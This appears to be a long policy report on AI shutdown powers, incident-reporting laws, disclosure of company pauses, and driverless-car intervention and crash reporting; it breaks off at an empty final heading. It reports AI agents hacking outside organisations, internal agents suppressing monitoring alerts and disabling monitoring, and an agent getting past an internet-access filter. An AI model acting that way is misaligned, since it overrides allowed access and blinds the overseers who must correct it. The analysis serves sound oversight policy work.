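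Disclosure matters more when the triggers for suspending a model are vague. If the law defined an incident exactly, a user who learned of an order could infer roughly what had happened. Under the bill, a notice that the government has suspended a model could mean that the model concealed something from its monitors, resisted a shutdown or merely ignored an instruction. The user can't tell from the notice whether last week's answers are still safe to rely on. Naming the category of incident would help her judge and would rarely reveal anything sensitive.

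Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the bill's shutdown power immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the rules demand. His point about speed has some force, since an intrusion can be over before officials have consulted one another. But the bill also requires companies to have working shutdown controls, which they could use without waiting for an order. His warning about a false baseline could also apply to notices. If the law requires a notice only after a government order, companies may come to accept not disclosing their own shutdowns as the standard.

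### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happened when AI systems caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents under a protocol he had fixed in advance. He retained 1,213 incidents, and in roughly 80% of them (about 970) the analysis found no stop.

Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the coding also recorded what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, this was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, while for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly the technical means. An official power to order shutdowns would help with the first group but do little for the second unless companies also built the controls. The AI Kill Switch Act is meant to provide both, though only for the largest developers.

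The 80% figure does not show how often people stop AI systems in general, because all the incidents in the collection involved harm, and a stop that prevented harm altogether would not appear in it. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. And a language model can only code what the description of an incident contains. If a company disabled a faulty feature and told nobody, the description would probably not mention it and the models would find no stop, so some of the 970 may be silent overrides.

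Fixing the protocol beforehand and using models from two laboratories make it less likely that Perez chose the rules to suit his conclusion. Even if the true share were well below 80%, many harmful systems would have kept running.

Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice as well as a technical one. His simplest example is an accident in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothes caught in the steps. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though nobody needed permission to use it. He died ten days later. Since people can fail to use even a clearly visible button, a company can't assume that its staff will use a control they have never practised with.

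AI agents add the problem that several organisations may each control only part of the activity. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so it could not have notified the agents' operator. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. A duty to notify users, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would not have helped, because Hugging Face needed a way to identify and warn the organisation that could prevent another attack.

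Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. He proposes that the law require a way to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it, and let officials order the companies that supply the computing infrastructure to halt it. Regulators and independent evaluators would also have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. In June 2026, that right would have let someone other than Anthropic and the government examine the jailbreak and decide whether it justified cutting off every customer.

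## Reports to authorities and pauses inside AI companies

When an AI company stops one of its own models, it usually decides for itself whether to tell anyone. Laws in the EU, California and New York require companies to report certain harms and dangerous events to an authority, but rarely require them to report a stop. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work because of safety problems. The public sometimes learned of a pause within days, but in one case only after almost six weeks.

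### What companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for such a disruption. A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

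Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can switch the system off at once, since this normally leaves the evidence intact, but it should report before starting repairs such as retraining, which may alter the evidence.

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily use to show compliance, sets deadlines for these reports. A first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other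 serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
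- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The item on deception does not apply to deception during a developer's test designed to provoke it.

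New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5), for deployers | Reason to think that use may present a risk; serious incidents | "Without undue delay" for a risk; immediately for a serious incident | Provider or distributor, and market surveillance authority | No publication required |
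| EU AI Act, Article 73, for providers | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | No publication required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |
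| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any suitable authority | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| California, recommendations of November 2026 | A wider range of incidents | 48 hours; 24 for imminent catastrophic risks | State government | Depends on the legislation |
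| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office |

Articles 26(5) and 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the first rules for high-risk systems apply. The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) is still a proposal in Congress, so American developers must currently follow state laws. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting duty in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least as strict, even if the reports do not go to California.

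The public will see very little of what companies report under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services sends the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that combines incidents and omits names. If the summary showed two deceptive models, a customer could not tell whether she had used either. The office may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

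### Shorter deadlines in California

Experts whose recommendations Governor Newsom released in November 2026 want to cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, CalMatters reported. The limit would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. SB 53 already sets a 24-hour limit for imminent risks of death or serious physical injury, so the proposed 24-hour limit may change less than the 48-hour one. However, the existing 24-hour rule lets a developer notify the police or another suitable authority instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

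OpenAI established on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If every rule in the table had been in force and had covered the attack, the first report would have been due on 22 July under California's proposal, 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August under SB 53. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

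That incident was hard to keep quiet because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Reporting deadlines matter more when only the company knows what happened, and they help only if the law covers the event. SB 53 probably didn't cover this one. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only under the item on deception. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills rather than trying to provoke deception. But the state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased a catastrophic risk.

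CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold as even higher, with reportable incidents limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. This is accurate for three of the four items but overlooks the one on deception. The legislature chose that threshold deliberately. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

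In his September order, Newsom asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. This would do more than the shorter deadline, since it would cover events that companies may not have to report at all under current law. Legislators could introduce bills based on the recommendations as early as 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting".

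California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". In the complaint, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleged that the full extent of the violations was unknown because OpenAI had not been open about them. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

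One event in the complaint fits SB 53 better than the Hugging Face attack does. Bonta noted OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deceiving the company during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. Whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI would have made that judgment first.

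### Stops that prevent the harm

Suppose a company is training a model to use the internet, and its monitoring shows the model collecting passwords for someone else's website. An engineer stops the run before the model uses any of them. Nobody has suffered serious harm, so there is no serious incident under Article 73, even if the model were part of a high-risk system. The code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches probably does not apply either, because there has been no breach. SB 53 would require a report only if the model had deceived the company and the law's other conditions were met.

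If the engineer had been an hour slower and the model had broken into the website, the company might well have had to report the incident within five days under the code. Companies have less to report when they stop their systems in time, so regulators will mostly hear about stops that came too late, though a successful stop may reveal just as much about what a model can do.

This matters for a law like SB 53, which is meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to manage their own risks while giving government the means to check their claims, so that later laws can rest on better information. It adds that California will have to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The same argument applies to near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), which are likely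 to be more common than disasters and allow people to learn without anyone being harmed.

Some information about a stop may still reach an authority. Under the EU code, a report on a serious incident should describe what the company did in response and any connected pattern of near misses, so a stop would appear in the report if it followed a reportable incident. A company that has signed the code must also update its safety report to the AI Office when its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable no longer hold. The company might have to make such an update if the password incident showed that its safeguards were inadequate.

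SB 53 is weaker on this point. Its reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to cover whether the developer stopped the model, for how long, or who decided to restart it. The Office of Emergency Services could add these questions. Unless it does, it would learn little about how a developer responded to a reportable incident unless the developer volunteered the information.

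Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A summary might mention a pause, but developers only have to summarise their assessments, and the summaries are confidential. If a large developer materially changes its published safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Pausing a model under the existing framework doesn't trigger this requirement.

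The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by claiming that its training had continued without safety problems when it had paused for one, though staying silent about the pause generally wouldn't break it.

Employees can fill part of this gap, because many people inside a company know when a large training run stops. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and the November recommendations would extend existing whistleblower protections to contractors and former staff. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also links to a portal where members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. An organisation attacked by a company's agents could use it. But the office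 must review only developers' reports, not the public's, and outsiders can't report a pause they don't know about.

### Suspending use under Article 26(5)

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act is the clearest exception to this pattern, because it requires deployers to stop using a system and report the risk even if no harm has occurred. If a deployer has reason to consider that using a high-risk system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

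In the payroll vacancy, for example, one recruiter noticed that the ranking tool had missed four years of work on a two-column CV. One such mistake would probably not trigger the duty. But if the employer then checked its log and found that the tool often lost experience from older applicants' CVs, the employer would have reason to suspect discrimination. It would have to stop using the tool and tell the supplier and the authority, even if recruiters had caught every error so far. The supplier could then warn its other customers, whose recruiters may have been less careful.

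An employer that doesn't record its recruiters' corrections is less likely to notice a pattern in them, and so less likely to have "reason to consider" that the tool is risky.

The duty has several limits:

- It applies to deployers of high-risk systems. A developer that pauses a model in training or in an internal test is usually outside it.
- The risk must arise from use in accordance with the instructions. If a hospital suspends a tool because staff have been using it for the wrong patients, the hospital could argue that it has nothing to report.
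- The report follows from the risk, so a deployer that drops a system for some other reason need not tell anyone. An employer with doubts about a tool might cancel the subscription, call it a cost saving and avoid an awkward letter to the authority. It would be breaking the law if it did suspect a risk, but the authority would have little chance of finding out.
- Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data. For banks and other financial institutions, compliance with governance rules in financial services law counts as fulfilling the duty to monitor the system. The text is less clear on whether this also replaces the duty to inform the authority.

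Article 26(5) also doesn't require the deployer to tell the people affected. Older applicants whom the tool had wrongly ranked last in previous months would hear nothing unless the employer reviewed their applications again. The deployer doesn't have to report when it resumes using the system either, so an authority that receives a notice in March may not know in June whether the tool is back in use.

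Providers have a similar duty under Article 20. If a provider learns that a high-risk system it has put on the market presents such a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities of the problem and any corrective action. The Act has no equally direct rule for general-purpose models, although most of the pauses companies disclosed in 2026 involved them.

### The pauses of 2026

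On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a model designed to work on long tasks. The pause had ended by then, so outsiders could not ask about it while it was in effect or comment on the conditions for restarting the model.

Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities on 23 July. The halt was one of its main responses to incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic announced the incidents a week later, but did not disclose the halt until 31 August, 39 days after it began. The post disclosing it also described a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier training environments.

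If the three break-ins counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU code, Anthropic would have had to describe its response to the AI Office, so the office may have known about the halt well before the public did. SB 53 probably did not require a report, for much the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case. Neither the code nor SB 53 required Anthropic to publish anything about the halt. Customers might have wanted to know about it, since a company that runs fewer tests has less evidence about how its models behave.

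OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, part of the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it restarted that run on 28 August. The public therefore knew about the second pause for at least ten days before it ended, and journalists and legislators could ask what had to change before the run restarted.

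The September pause became public fastest. OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. Within five days of the incident, it had announced a much wider pause, covering all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, though some press reports connected the pause with earlier events, when agents had probed US government websites.

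OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but gave no date. It is unclear whether the pause has ended. None of the rules in the table requires a company to announce the end of a voluntary pause, even if it announced the beginning. A notice of the restart would be at least as useful to the public as the first notice, because restarting could expose people to the danger again. The notice could state which safeguards are new and whether anyone outside the company has tested them.

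All of these cases come from the companies' own announcements, so they do not show how often AI companies pause their models. Only two companies are on the list, and they may pause more often than their competitors or just be more open about it. The delays are approximate because OpenAI did not always give a clear starting date. A company can announce a pause while it is still going on, as OpenAI did in August and September.

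Pauses in training also differ from most of the silent overrides described so far because they directly affect few people outside the company. When OpenAI sent a user's message to another model, the user received a different answer, but its customers keep using the same products when it pauses the training of an unreleased model. Notifying each customer would therefore have little purpose. The reason to disclose a pause is what it reveals about the danger, and an authority is best placed to use that information. Halting a service that people already use, by contrast, affects them immediately.

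To close the gap, a legislature could give developers a duty modelled on Article 26(5). A company that stopped a powerful model because it suspected a serious risk would have to tell the authority what it had stopped and why, and report again before restarting. It would not have to report stops for broken hardware or faulty data. The company would still be the one to classify its reason for stopping, so the authority would need access to internal messages or logs from the time of the decision to check that classification.

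California's plans make such a duty more important. As Al Bayan describes the recommendations, the state would order a shutdown only if the developer could not or would not contain a fault itself, so nearly all stops would probably be voluntary. The state would learn least about these voluntary stops, in which companies had acted as it wanted, unless the expanded reporting rules covered them.

### The Medicare portal

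OpenAI was also late in notifying Australia about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This was a late report rather than a pause, but it shows another weakness in the rules.

Most of them direct the report to a regulator that supervises the AI company. The organisation affected by the incident needs the information sooner, since it has to check its logs, change passwords, find out whether anyone's data was exposed and warn the people who use its service. If the incident is in one country and the AI company is in another, a report to the company's own regulator may not help the affected organisation unless that regulator passes it on.

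SB 53 does not require a developer to notify an organisation that its model has attacked. The 24-hour notice goes to an authority with jurisdiction, and is required only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. An intrusion into a health insurance website may not pose that risk. California's Office of Emergency Services may forward reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closer to notifying the organisation, because the report goes to an authority in the country where the incident occurred. But the organisation still depends on that authority to inform it if the provider does not.

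Other laws, contracts or cooperation between governments may fill this gap in some cases, but an explicit duty would be simple to write. It could require a developer that learns its model has entered someone else's system without permission to tell the owner immediately, before finishing its own investigation. The first message would only need to give the time, the system concerned and a contact, and the technical explanation could follow.

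### AI in California's critical infrastructure

Similar problems arise when a public body runs the AI system. California's Senate Bill 833, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, covered state agencies that use AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure, such as water supply, transport or energy. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. *SB 833* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the version the committee considered that July.

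In that version, a person had to monitor each such system in real time and approve its proposed actions before they took effect. If prior approval would substantially disrupt the system's operation, the agency could instead review the system's actions periodically. Every year, trained staff also had to assess the system's performance, its risks and any changes needed in human oversight. The agency would send the state's Department of Technology a summary, which would be exempt from the California Public Records Act.

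Suppose a water agency's software proposes to open a gate during a storm, and an engineer rejects the plan because it would flood a road. The bill was meant to make such overrides possible, but it did not explicitly require the agency to log the rejection or to count rejections in its yearly assessment. Even if the assessment mentioned that the engineer had rejected forty plans that winter, residents beside the road could not use the public records law to obtain the summary. This exemption, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, covers harmless details as well as sensitive ones.

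An earlier version of the bill also included an incident reporting system, which McNerney agreed to remove. The committee attributed the removal to several concerns, including possible conflicts with related bills. Industry groups led by TechNet had objected that reports would contain trade secrets, that the state might not be able to protect them from hackers, and that it could publish individual events on a website before anyone had established the facts. The committee said that removing the system seemed to have resolved the industry's main concern.

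First accounts of an incident are often wrong, so TechNet's objection to early publication is reasonable. It supports publishing later or publishing totals, but it doesn't justify having no reports. SB 53 addresses concerns about trade secrets by keeping reports confidential. The July version of SB 833 had neither incident reports nor public summaries.

The committee's analysis also shows the risk of relying on agencies to describe their own systems. When the Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, all 198 that replied said they did not. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the broad and growing use of AI in agencies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies may have interpreted "high-risk" narrowly, since the state's definition covers only systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly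 significant effects. Software that controls a floodgate might fall outside it. A company deciding whether its own pause was a response to a "serious risk" would have the same room for interpretation. That is a reason to ask for plain facts as well, such as how many times staff stopped the system and for how long.

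## Published counts of interventions in driverless cars

AI companies rarely have to report when someone stops or corrects a system before it does harm. Companies that test driverless cars in California have had to report such interventions every year since 2014, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the reports. They count disengagements, in which a person or the system switches off the automated driving. The DMV has concluded that this count gives too little information about safety, and in April 2026 it adopted rules that replace the count. California's experience is probably the best guide to what would happen if AI companies had to publish how often they override their systems.

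### What California counted

Under the old rule, a company with a testing permit had to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The company reported the date, type of road and cause of each disengagement, who or what initiated it, and its own monthly test miles. California relied on the company to decide which events to report, whereas the recorder in UN Regulation 157 stores them automatically.

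Technical failures are fairly easy to recognise, but whether a driver had to step in for safety depends on what the car would otherwise have done. Suppose a test driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles nearby. One company might report this, while another might study the sensor data, conclude that the car was about to slow down anyway and leave it out.

California's DMV has described the duty to report disengagements in two ways. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes disengagements as cases in which a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern. But according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

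The reports also omitted a lot of driving, including any in simulations, on private roads, in other states or by cars below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but the driver must stay attentive throughout. A Level 3 car does all the driving in some conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no such driver. Cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a company to move beyond testing, were also exempt, so a company's most thoroughly tested cars could disappear from the figures when they began to carry the public.

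Companies with California testing permits drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The total for the previous year was 4,498,066 miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and the year before that it was over 9 million. When the DMV announced the latest reports, it gave no total for disengagements and warned that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

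People still use these counts to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cited the 2025 data against Nuro, Uber's partner in a new robotaxi service. Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, compared with 2,044 in 2024, so its rate of disengagements more than tripled. The rate alone doesn't show whether Nuro's cars became less reliable, the company moved to harder streets, or it told its drivers to step in sooner.

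### How a better car can get a worse score

Suppose two companies, Harbour and Meadow, each test their cars for 100,000 miles. Harbour drives mostly in the city centre and Meadow mostly in quiet suburbs. All the figures are invented:

| | Harbour | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Takeovers needed in the suburbs | 2 (1 per 10,000 miles) | 16 (2 per 10,000 miles) |
| City miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
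| Takeovers needed in the city | 64 (8 per 10,000 miles) | 20 (10 per 10,000 miles) |
| Miles per needed takeover | 1,515 | 2,778 |
| Takeovers reported | 200 | 18 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 500 | 5,556 |

Harbour's car needs fewer takeovers per mile than Meadow's in both the city and the suburbs. But Harbour's overall figure is worse because it does 80% of its driving in the city, where both cars need more takeovers. If each company had driven half its miles in the city and half in the suburbs, Harbour would have needed a takeover every 2,222 miles and Meadow every 1,667.

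The companies' different definitions of a disengagement make the distortion much larger. Harbour tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and reports all 200 takeovers, including 134 that turn out to be unnecessary. Meadow replays each takeover in a simulator and reports only the 18 in which it thinks the car would have hit something. It leaves out another 18 in which the car would have broken a traffic rule or narrowly missed someone. A newspaper that divides miles by reported disengagements will rate Meadow's car eleven times higher than Harbour's, even though Meadow's is worse.

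Such comparisons also give Harbour an incentive to make its tests more dangerous, because its published rate improves if its drivers wait a little longer before they brake.

### The measures that replace disengagements

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others start in stages. The rules replace the required disengagement reports with reports on system failures, immobilised driverless cars, hard braking, miles driven and collisions. The police can also send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic rule. According to Inside Global Tech, they could do so from 1 July 2026, and the company must respond within 72 hours.

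The hard braking measure leaves companies little room for judgement. The version the DMV proposed in February applies to test cars on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. It counts each time a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). Software can find every such event in the car's data, so two companies should get the same count from the same drive. But the measure leaves out many city streets, where the limit is lower.

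The new count of system failures is narrower than the old count of disengagements. It includes a test driver's takeover only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This excludes Harbour's precautionary takeovers, as the DMV intended. Companies had argued that the old rule led them to overreport routine events, and the DMV agreed that the rule had not provided meaningful safety insights.

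However, the new definition may also exclude some informative cases. If all the sensors work but the software misjudges a cyclist's speed, and the driver brakes in time, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The hard braking measure might count that event, but only on a fast road.

### Advice from a distant worker

A worker elsewhere can help a car that has nobody at the wheel. In remote assistance, the worker views the situation through the car's cameras and advises its driving system. For example, a car that meets an unexpected road closure might request help, and the worker might suggest a way around it. The driving system then accepts or rejects the suggestion. In remote driving, the worker controls the car directly.

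Disengagement counts can leave out remote advice because the automated driving stays on. The advice is still an override if it changes what the car would have done. It is often a silent override, since a passenger may notice the car hesitate without knowing that a person helped.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Markey's office published the companies' written replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*.

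Waymo wrote in its reply of 17 February that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the United States and half in the Philippines. They support more than 3,000 cars, which together drive over 4 million miles a week. The assistants give advice only when a car requests it, and the car usually resolves the issue before they answer. Waymo logs every interaction and regularly audits the logs, but it withheld the number of requests as a trade secret.

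That number is hard to estimate from the size of the staff. Seventy people on duty around the clock could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every three miles driven, if each answer took 30 seconds and they never paused. The true figure could be anywhere below that, and the limit would be higher if answers took less time.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote workers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility argued that companies do not measure this in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests for advice is not material, partly because its cars send them even when they could confidently proceed.

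These are fair objections to publishing only a raw total. Waymo's assistants also check whether a car is clean or occupied, which has nothing to do with how it drives. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan, which would exclude the cleanliness checks. May Mobility's objection is a good reason for a regulator to write a standard definition.

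A standard would also have to distinguish remote advice from remote control. Aurora's remote workers cannot drive its trucks, while Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had not used it outside training. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped car.

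A remote worker's bad advice can lead to a driving error even if the worker never touches the controls. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. The automation stayed on and, as described, the car hit nothing, so neither a disengagement count nor a crash count would have included the event.

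California's new rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff, but the measures the DMV lists do not include how often those staff advise cars. At the federal level, Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a public consultation on new guidance that covers remote assistance, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill with reporting requirements. For now, companies largely keep the number of remote interventions in their internal logs.

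### The 30 seconds before a crash

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects reports of crashes rather than interventions. The current version of its reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Unlike California's disengagement reports, the order covers Level 2 systems.

A company must report a serious enough crash if the automation was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The company has five days to report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For cars at Level 3 or above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and many less serious crashes go into a monthly report.

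Suppose a Level 2 system switches off and returns control to the driver one second before the car hits a parked fire engine. The company must report the crash because the system was active within the 30 seconds before impact. If the rule covered only automation that was active on impact, the company would not have to report it.

In 2022, while investigating Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA examined 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles and found that the system had switched off, on average, less than a second before impact. It may have done so because it could not handle the situation, so the finding doesn't show that Tesla designed it to avoid blame. But a driver can do very little in one second, so a record that the human was in control would be misleading.

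NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the 30-second window allows for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is driving. The order also counts attempts to switch on the automation that the system rejected. The window therefore includes some crashes the automation did not cause. If a driver switches the system off, drives for 25 seconds and then runs a red light, the company may still have to report the crash.

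Donald Trump's transition team reportedly recommended repealing the order in late 2024 and called its data collection excessive, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. NHTSA instead narrowed the order in 2025. In May 2026 it decided to keep that version unchanged, and it plans to turn the order into a regulation.

The crash reports are no better suited to ranking companies than the disengagement reports. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crashes a year from cars at Level 3 or above and 3,704 from Level 2 cars. Only makers of the more automated cars must also report minor crashes, so the higher figure does not show that those cars are more dangerous. If only the five-day reports count, their figure falls to 2,810, below the 3,704 for Level 2 cars. Neither comparison gives a crash rate, because NHTSA does not collect mileage under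 its reporting order. NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes put their systems in the wrong category.

A company that monitors its cars closely may look worse, like Harbour with its cautious drivers. Engadget reported that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes companies had reported by late 2024. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out that Tesla has more cars with these systems on the road and collects more crash data in real time. A company that only learns of crashes when customers complain will report fewer of them.

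NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses or successful interventions by automated systems, because of the extra work for companies. The order also doesn't cover crashes that a test driver prevents. Since California has stopped collecting reports of disengagements, many successful human interventions will no longer appear in NHTSA's or California's figures.

Even the crashes that companies do report can be hard to understand, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the system, whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further fatal crashes in the federal records, but redactions limited what the public could learn about them. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they do not seek confidentiality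 for their written accounts.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

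Cruise's first written report to NHTSA and a follow-up report later that month described the collision but omitted the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging when the company met officials on 3 October. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems interfered and nobody pointed out what happened after the first stop. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended before the car moved again.

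The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company halted its driverless cars across the country. California's Public Utilities Commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty, and NHTSA imposed one of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, but losing the permits almost certainly cost Cruise far more. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business a month later.

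The crucial fact that Cruise left out belonged in the written account of the crash, which companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. A count of crashes would not have revealed the omission, because it would have included this crash either way, and a count of disengagements would not have revealed it either, because no human took over from the car. Officials could establish what was missing because they could compare Cruise's reports with video the car had recorded.

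### Comparing counts from AI services

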